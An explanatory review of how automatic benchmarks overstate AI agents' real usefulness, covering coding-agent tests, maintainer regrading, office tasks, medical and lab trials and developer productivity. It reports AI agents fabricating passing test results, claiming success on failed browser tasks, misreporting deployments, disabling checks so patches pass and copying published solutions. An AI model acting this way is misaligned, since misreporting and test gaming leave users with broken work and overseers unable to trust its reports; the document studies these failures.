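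Coding agents seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made by developers and agents in 2025 in 2,168 repositories configured for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The gap was slightly smaller in repositories with more agent activity (36% compared with 28%).

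Hora and Robbes identified agents by the author and co-author names on each commit, so they counted code that a person copied from a model without credit as human work. They identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code. Their figures therefore measure how common mocks are, not how often a mock hid a fault, and many mocks are reasonable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real use in which a mock did hide a fault. A rebuilt plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, then hung when the user tried it with the actual services.

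Sometimes an agent has only the imitation to work with. Its container may lack a password for the payment service or a network connection to reach it. FeatureLoop's own tests run with the network disabled, so they can't show whether a feature works with an outside service as it is today. Such restrictions leave part of the user path untested, and a reader can't tell which part unless the agent says so.

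Programs also depend on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. A fresh container may install the newest version of a library while the live server keeps an older one. If the repair uses an option that exists only in the newer version, it works in the container and crashes on the server. Reading the repaired file will not reveal the problem, because the difference is in what else is installed on the machine. When libraries fail to install, a test may never start. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies how coding agents deal with obstacles, treats the outcome as unknown when dependency setup fails, as Gao does when a test runner crashes.

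Test data can be too regular to reveal a program's mistakes. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked agents to write programs for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its vibration program only on a perfect cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed these tests but failed on a distorted mesh, where the pieces are irregular. A cube is a natural first test because its geometry is simple, but that simplicity can hide mistakes in how a program handles geometry.

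Hamdi and colleagues analysed 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that turned out to be wrong. Inadequate coverage of this sort appeared in 73.1% of them, and in 28.5% the agent's test contained the same error as its program. Kimi K3, for instance, misunderstood a material parameter and calculated the expected answers for its tests from that misunderstanding. More realistic data would not have helped in that case, because the expected answers were also wrong. Three language models assigned these labels, and a fourth decided the 145 cases in which they disagreed. Like FeatureLoop's labels, they cover only failures.

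The version under test may also differ from the version in use. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old build, and the health check's output had shown the older version.

In 15 of the 249 failures that Hamdi and colleagues analysed, the agent instead edited its code after the last test and submitted the new version unchecked. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests and then changed how its program updated a material's permanent deformation. The new version produced a negative total, which is physically impossible. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in one harness, which allowed submission whenever the latest command had finished without an error. It did not check that the submitted code was the code the agent had run.

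### Files that never reached the disk

Many agents propose changes in a working copy for a person to inspect before accepting. This protects the original files, but it adds another place where a check can pass while the originals stay unchanged. In May 2026 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, complained of this in a detailed post titled *Antigravity bug* (2026). The tool displayed changes to seven files, two of them new. The user clicked "Accept all", and the agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reported that it had implemented the feature and all the tests had passed.

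The user then searched the whole disk and found neither new file, and the project's history contained no matching changes. When the user presented this evidence, the agent said that its writing tools had put the changes in a "shadow filesystem" pending approval. It said that it had run the tests before the files existed on the real disk and had made up the passing results.

The search results are fairly good evidence that the new files were missing, although they come from one user and one machine. The model's explanation is much weaker evidence, because the same model had just given a false report. It also doesn't explain why nothing reached the disk after the user clicked "Accept all". The complaint is also inconsistent, because the user first says that none of the seven changes existed but later accepts that one of them partly did. Someone with access to Antigravity's internal records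 would have to settle whether the tool failed to write the files, the model invented its tool results, or both.

Inventing results is a different fault from running a real test in the wrong environment, though both can lead an agent to report success. Invented results aren't confined to one product. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found fabricated success, meaning claims of results or completion backed by fake evidence, in 26% of the failed command-line runs it examined. A more realistic test environment can't help if the agent misreports what happened there.

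A forum author tried to measure how far such reports can be trusted by running a browser agent 160 times, with two models and four small tasks. After each run, a program compared the state of the web page with a success condition that the author had set in advance and hidden from the agent. In 91 runs, the agent claimed success although the page did not meet the condition. It did not report failure in any of the 160 runs.

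This is weak evidence about how often agents misreport. One person built the harness and ran it, with only 20 runs for each combination of model and task. Both models logged in to a website every time, but together they failed 77 of 80 runs on two of the other tasks. Such frequent failure on simple tasks may be partly due to the harness, which showed the agent only the page's visible text and the positions of its elements. When the author deliberately ended the session halfway through a login, one of the models did notice and report the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

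An earlier series of runs with another model, Llama-3.3-70B, better shows how a false report can arise. The agent logged in and correctly noted that a "Logout" link proved it had. In 34 of 89 runs, it then clicked that link, logged itself out, and still reported success. The agent had checked the right environment, the real page on the real site, but its next action made the check out of date, much as a late edit does to a tested program.

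### What an agent can do about it

An agent can avoid many of these errors by reproducing the fault as a user would see it before changing any code. For the booking service, this means opening the confirmation page, seeing the wrong hour, making the repair, restarting the server and opening the same page again. Seeing the wrong hour before the repair shows that the check can detect the fault. If the page already shows the right hour in the container, the container lacks whatever causes the fault on the live server, and the agent can look for that difference before writing a repair.

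Feng and colleagues apply the same rule to their own tests. Each test of a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's reference version of the program and pass on the version that adds the feature. A test that passes on both can't show whether the new feature works. When a live server is too risky to touch, an agent can apply the rule in a copy with the same settings, library versions and build.

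In FeatureLoop, agents' success rate rose from 51.6% to 64.1% when they received reports based on user-path checks that somebody else had run. The agents also got extra attempts, so the reports may not account for all of the 12.5-point gain. The result also doesn't show what would happen if a developer told agents to choose and run such checks themselves.

Before reporting that a repair is live, the agent should compare the version the server is running with the version that contains the repair. This takes one command if the program displays a version number. In the case of the healthy service running the old build, this information was already on the screen. A harness can enforce a similar rule for submissions by accepting only the exact code that passed the last test.

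Hamdi and colleagues gave the testing to a second agent. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them from the specification, without seeing the source code or the first agent's conversation. Only the tester could approve a submission. The researchers estimate that this pair would succeed on three attempts in a row 88.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote a program in a single pass.

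Those single models could not run their code, so the gain reflects the combined effect of running code, revising it and using a separate tester. The best result for one agent with tools was 78.8%, but that agent used a different model, Claude Opus 5. A separate tester could help catch errors when a programmer's tests repeat the programmer's mistake. It would not have found missing time-zone files on a live server, because both agents worked in sandboxes.

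Training can also help. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over from a smaller one to check and repair its solutions, then trained the smaller model on those checks and repairs. Across three Qwen models, success on command-line tasks rose by about 10 to 17 percentage points. Some of the gain came from better first solutions rather than better checking.

When an agent can't check the user path, it can still report which environment it tested in. For the booking service, the agent could accurately report that the time function returned the right hour in a fresh container with invented bookings, and that it had not opened the confirmation page or checked which version the live server was running. The repair might still fail, but the owner would know what to check next. The agent should also report any obstacle that led it to test a substitute. If it doesn't mention that a file was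 missing, for example, the owner has no reason to suspect that it tested with an invented one.

Getting agents to write such reports is hard. *Knowing When to Stop* tests an intervention that lets an agent hand a task back when it meets an obstacle and resume once someone has removed the obstacle. In the first phase of the runs, the number of reports that marked the work as verified without a relevant test of the final code fell from 13 to 5 out of 510. Over the complete runs, including the work after resumption, it rose from 22 to 32. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the study provides no evidence that the intervention reduced unsupported claims overall. The results also warrant caution because a single AI assistant reviewed the records and could see the overall results.

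## The same work judged by automatic tests and by people who would use it

The tests that exposed the agents' mistakes in FeatureLoop were also automatic, and code can pass automatic tests even if no project would want to keep it. In a *regrading study*, researchers measure how often this happens by taking work that a model has already finished, scoring it by the benchmark's rule, and asking the people who would have to accept it whether they would. Because both verdicts concern the same work, any disagreement must come from the grading, not from a harder task, a weaker model or an unlucky run.

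### Passing the tests with work left to do

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an early study of this kind in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues, meaning reported bugs and requested features, from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues came from METR's trial of developer speed, and the projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each. Claude produced a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, for each issue. METR then ran the tests that the original human author had written for the same change, using Claude's own workspace so that a missing library was unlikely to affect the result.

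The model passed these tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand, one per issue, and asked whether the project could *merge* each patch (add it to the main version of the code) without substantial extra work. They judged that none could be merged as it stood.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 patches had also failed the tests. Only the other four are evidence of a gap between the two standards. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's rules on formatting or types, and two had other problems such as brittle code. One did not do its main job correctly even though it had passed. If reviewers would accept half of all passing patches, they would still reject four in a row about one time in sixteen. The study shows that a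 patch can pass and still be unfinished, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to finish the work. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical issue. If these estimates are right, the agent had done a good part of the job. But METR calls them very rough, and the four passing patches may have been for easier issues, which would make the saving smaller.

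### Asking the maintainers

METR's staff did not run either project, so they had to guess what its maintainers would accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers judged the patches themselves. A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review. The study uses SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI has abandoned. Its 500 issues come from 12 open-source projects, and its tests come from the human solutions. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Apparently 265 of these patches had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check.

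Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. To account for the rejections that even human patches receive, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The automatic scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores before this adjustment, and still 24.2 points higher after it. According to METR, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

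METR's adjustment, which divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, gives the true share of good patches if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%, and the adjustment would overstate the models' performance. It could also understate it, because the human patches are already part of the projects and a maintainer might have recognised some and accepted them for that reason. The proper baseline would then be lower than 68%, and the gap smaller.

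METR repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so it was less sensitive to a reviewer's taste. Without adjustment for the baseline, the automatic scores were still 23.8 points higher. So the gap doesn't come only from patches that needed one last correction.

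Prejudice against AI code is not a good explanation either. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed from its style. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem that all four passing patches had to some degree in the 2025 study. The reviews differed from ordinary ones because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code. METR made up for this by telling them the patches had passed a set of tests.

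The gap varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether the project has stricter standards or that person does.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. They rejected others because the patch did not solve the issue or broke something else. The tests should have caught those faults but were too weak, like the Django test that let an ineffective flush command through. Better tests could catch many of these faults, but it is harder to test whether the next programmer will understand the code.

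METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study measures how far a passing score overstates the value of an unrevised patch, which is a narrower question than whether the models could have satisfied the maintainers.

### Work that comes without tests

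Most office work has no tests to rerun. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to judge how well models do such work by giving them tasks that its own staff do. In an early attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. The agent transferred part of the text to one site but handled the footnotes badly.

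Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round that followed in October 2026, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded each result against a *rubric*, a list of what it would require from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

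Those models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so they had not done 65% of the job in any useful sense. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A clear write-up of that experiment might still earn points on a rubric, but nobody could rely on its conclusion. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on all of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

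*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Their predecessors were also close on the index, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but they had tied on Epoch's tasks the month before.

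This comparison is weaker evidence about grading than METR's because Epoch did not hold the work fixed. The index and the office tasks differ in what the models had to do, what material they had to find themselves, and who judged the result. Any of these differences could have produced the 17-point gap. There were also few tasks in October, and if the number was similar in November, a few of them could account for much of the gap.

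The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the models will always appear to fall short of automation on the tasks that remain.

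The result also depends on whose standard Epoch applies. On a data centre analysis task, two Claude models reached the level that Hong would expect from a contractor. An organisation that normally buys such analysis from contractors might reasonably accept work that Epoch would not accept from its staff.

### When the test contains help that real work lacks

The maintainers and Epoch's graders had requirements that automatic tests don't check. A test can also be easier than real work because the answer is available in the test environment. SWE-bench Verified consists of old issues that the projects have already fixed, so an agent that finds a fix can copy it, which isn't possible for a new bug that nobody has fixed yet.

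In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described this problem. It uses the term *solution contamination* for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the setting the test imitates. The model finds the answer during the test, so it need not have seen the answer in training.

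An agent's copy of a project usually includes the project's history of saved changes. If the benchmark's builders forget to remove changes made after an issue was reported, the agent can look up how the project solved it. Other users of SWE-bench Verified had reported agents doing this, so CAISI searched the records of its own tests. It found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, including one that altered tests related to the issue it was working on, but found no case in which the model had viewed the actual fix.

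Models found more answers on the internet. In 2 of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the library and used it to solve the issue. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises in which participants must retrieve hidden text from a practice system, CAISI confirmed that GPT-5 had found three solutions online and o3 had found one. Competitors often publish walkthroughs of these exercises afterwards. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the human patch on GitHub, which hosts both projects, and METR excluded those runs.

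What the agents did would often be sensible in real work, where a programmer with a faulty library should check whether a newer version has fixed the fault. CAISI had left the internet on because agents needed it to install the software for a task. Cutting the connection would prevent the copying but also make the test less like a programmer's normal work. A more precise remedy is to remove only material newer than the issue, from both the project's history and the sites the agent can reach.

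A regrading study would not catch this fault. A copied fix passes the tests, and a maintainer who reviews it will probably approve it because it is the solution the project itself chose. The result still overstates how well the model would do on a new issue. Someone has to look at how the agent produced the patch to find the copying. CAISI had a language model search the records and had people confirm each successful case, but it warns that the search may have missed some.

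Regrading is much better at catching what CAISI calls *grader gaming*, in which an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. In one case, the model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail when certain keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but the model disabled the check instead, and its patch passed. A maintainer would probably notice this at once.

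CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with patches fitted to the tests in ways like this. It found no such patches from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, two of the models whose work METR's maintainers reviewed. The two groups looked at different runs, but such patches probably explain very little of METR's 24-point gap. Most of the rejected patches seem to have been ordinary attempts that fell short of what the maintainers wanted.

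### The case for automatic scoring

The later study by METR shows how much the low cost and speed of automatic tests matter. Even with four paid maintainers, it covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Expert reviews also usually cover old models. The newest in this study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models in use at the end of 2026.

The 68% baseline means that maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Defenders of automatic tests can also argue that such inconsistent judgement may be a poor replacement for a test that gives the same result every time. But researchers can measure this inconsistency with human patches and reduce its effect by reviewing more work, while repeating an automatic test won't reveal a fault that it doesn't check for.

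Automatic tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives one reason: programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change. METR looked for this error by showing maintainers the 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work for only one of them. The audit's figure was far higher, but it came from problems that models often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random either, so neither figure is a fair estimate for the whole benchmark.

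A better objection is that the reviewers' standards may be higher than other users need. The projects in both METR studies are large and mature, and they need thorough documentation and consistent code because many people will work on them for years. Someone who wants a script for one afternoon may be happy with a patch that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject. The maintainers' acceptance rate also comes from one environment, and it may not hold for a small company's internal tools.

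The most common defence of automatic scores is that they show progress over time even if each score is too high. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) takes roughly this view of three benchmarks built from paid digital work. Brand and Burnham expect scores to rise along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole job.

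METR's data support part of this defence. The study converts each model's results into a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculated it once from the automatic tests and once from the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
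| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both methods put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last, so the tests detected a large improvement. The tests are less reliable for the models in between. GPT-5 is second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4 does slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the tests but slightly worse by the maintainers' decisions.

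The exact minutes are unreliable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data. METR treats the overstatement itself, about sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the solid finding. Its evidence on the speed of progress is weaker still. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic ones, but that difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing.

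A language model could grade at scale without being limited to what a test can run, and METR asks how well this would work. Hong found, discouragingly, that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. An AI grader would therefore need its own regrading study before anyone relied on it.

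A company can keep the speed of automatic tests and correct for much of the overstatement by reviewing a sample of the passing patches. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of a company's issues, and its programmers would accept half of a random sample of the passing patches. The company should expect usable patches for about 30% of its issues. If the sample contains 60 patches, roughly what METR had for each of its later models, the acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the forecast runs from about 22% to 38%. The company could use that forecast to plan how much checking its programmers will have to do, but not to choose between two similar models. It would also have to repeat the review when it changes models, because a correction estimated on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have made the forecast for GPT-5 much too high.

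## Trials that add the people a benchmark leaves out

A maintainer who regrades a patch sees it only after the model has finished. In many other uses, people take part while the model is working. Patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot, customers argue with a booking agent, and security staff try to remove an intruder from a network. Benchmarks usually replace these people with a written case or another model, or leave them out. The score then describes only the model, although the claim that matters is about how the model and the people perform together.

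Researchers can test the larger claim with a *randomised trial*, in which they randomly choose which people or tasks get a model and then compare the results with and without it. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the model. The trial also shows how well people do without the model, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

### Patients who use a chatbot

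In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models correctly named the patient's condition 95% of the time when they answered alone, but members of the public using them did so 34% of the time. The trial also measured how often each group correctly chose what the patient should do next, such as stay at home or go to hospital. Raman and colleagues report that the models alone chose correctly 56% of the time and people using them 44%. That gap is 12 percentage points, compared with 61 for naming the condition, so a benchmark can be far more misleading about one part of a consultation than about another.

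People who used the models did no better than people who had none. This result matters most to anyone who wants to offer such a chatbot to the public, and it depends on the comparison group. If people without a model had identified only 10% of conditions, the 34% identified by people with one would have been a large improvement.

Patients may leave out or misreport information, and they may not follow the advice they get, so the model's score alone is too optimistic. But participants in the trial worked from prepared medical scenarios, not their own symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it better than a participant would, or might be too frightened to describe it well, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result.

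Even a trial that includes the right people can measure the wrong thing. Raman and colleagues describe Abaluck and colleagues' study of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. With a model's help, the workers rethought their diagnoses and test orders, and they preferred the notes it helped write, so a survey of their opinions would have made the model look useful. But they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

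### Doctors without colleagues

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported a much more favourable result in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026).

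The size of that advantage depends on what the doctors were allowed to use. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. Letting the doctors look things up therefore reduced the system's success rate from almost four times theirs to a little over twice theirs.

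Microsoft's 2025 version of the test had compared the software only with doctors working without help. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 American and British doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They solved 19.9% of the cases, while the software solved 85%.

The doctors in the 2026 study still worked alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study included neither. If reference materials alone added 14 percentage points, the right specialist would probably add considerably more. The study therefore probably overstates how much the system would improve on a good hospital. It is a fairer guide for a patient whose only alternative is one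 general practitioner. On a separate set of emergency cases, the gap was smaller, with the system at 80% and doctors at 47%.

The choice of cases may also favour the system. Journals tend to publish cases of unusual diseases, while doctors in ordinary clinics mostly see common ones. Testing the system in such a clinic would show how often it suspects a rare disease in someone who doesn't have it. The cases also came from a published series, so some of them may have been in a model's training data.

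The simulation did not show what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A real patient might forget a symptom, and a doctor might reject a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, says that most comparisons of AI with clinicians also rely on simulated or written cases and so do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

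MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its gain came from stronger underlying models. But the contrast with the chatbot trial shouldn't be attributed to newer models. The same model could produce both results, because the trial measured how well patients did with a model's help, and Microsoft tested a system without patients.

### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biology, including questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Biosecurity researchers worry that this knowledge could help a novice make a dangerous virus. But written tests don't measure whether a novice can understand a model's advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand.

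Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Most of these models were from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The core tasks modelled the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

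Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" here mostly means that the result was inconclusive.

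The novices' partial progress is more informative and suggests a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. If models had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical analysis, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

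The records also suggest why high test scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. People who used the models ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but ordered the right ones about as often. An expert might have caught these mistakes. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and those who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video is better at showing how to handle cells.

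Later models could still be harmful, because they may give the right sequence and people may get better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. The trial doesn't rule out such help either, since its interval includes a doubling of success.

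Novices using the same models outside the trial could do better or worse than its participants did. The trial made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, because it supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But it also made success harder by keeping participants from asking other people for help and from using the models outside the sessions. The firmest conclusion is only that expert-level scores on written tests did not guarantee a large benefit to novices in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with newer models in the same laboratory could show whether that has changed.

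### Developers on their own projects

Early experiments on programming found large benefits from AI. In one, developers building a very simple web server worked 56% faster with AI. But the task was small and self-contained, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Experienced developers mostly work on large projects they know well, so they already have much of the knowledge a model would otherwise supply.

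*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of such work. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task and predicted how long it would take before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. The trial therefore compared tasks done by the same people. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

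Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. A model can evidently complete many programming tasks and still slow down someone who could do them quickly alone. Becker and colleagues caution that the result does not rule out AI being useful in other work, or later models helping in the same projects.

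METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (early 2025) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

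The change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup is consistent with better tools, but both later intervals include zero. METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to the true effect because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants admitted keeping certain tasks out of it. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

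Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 80% of the time on 20 of them and 5% on the rest, so it would save 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves those 20 tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers did not finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. If those were the long ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another and could not easily say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say how much larger. One reanalysis,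 *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a high figure, so 20% is an illustration and not a best guess.

The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The trial also missed large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to describe for the study, although AI might have helped more with them. The 19% slowdown may therefore have overstated how much AI slowed these developers across all their work, even if it was accurate for the tasks they submitted.

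### Models that play the customer

Trials with people are expensive, so many benchmarks use a second language model as the user. In τ-bench, a model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. The agent being tested has to help the customer by talking with them and using the company's database, while following the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

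Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept everything else the same, including the agent (GPT-5.2) and the 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its 495 conversations with people. They also tested it with 31 simulators, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. The margin of error on the 63.6% is about 4 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

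The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, were too easy to serve. They were polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. In one task about returning an air purifier, the simulator gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. The person took eight turns, gave a little information at a time when asked, and once answered "I am not sure". An agent that has practised only on the simulator has had little chance to show whether it can serve such a customer.

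The true gap may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations in which an AI judge rated the participant as playing the part well. If this screening mostly removed confused or careless participants, it removed people much like the customers who are hardest for an agent to help. On the other hand, the participants were pretending to want a refund, so they may have been less persistent than real customers. They were also all in the United States, and most reported English as their main language.

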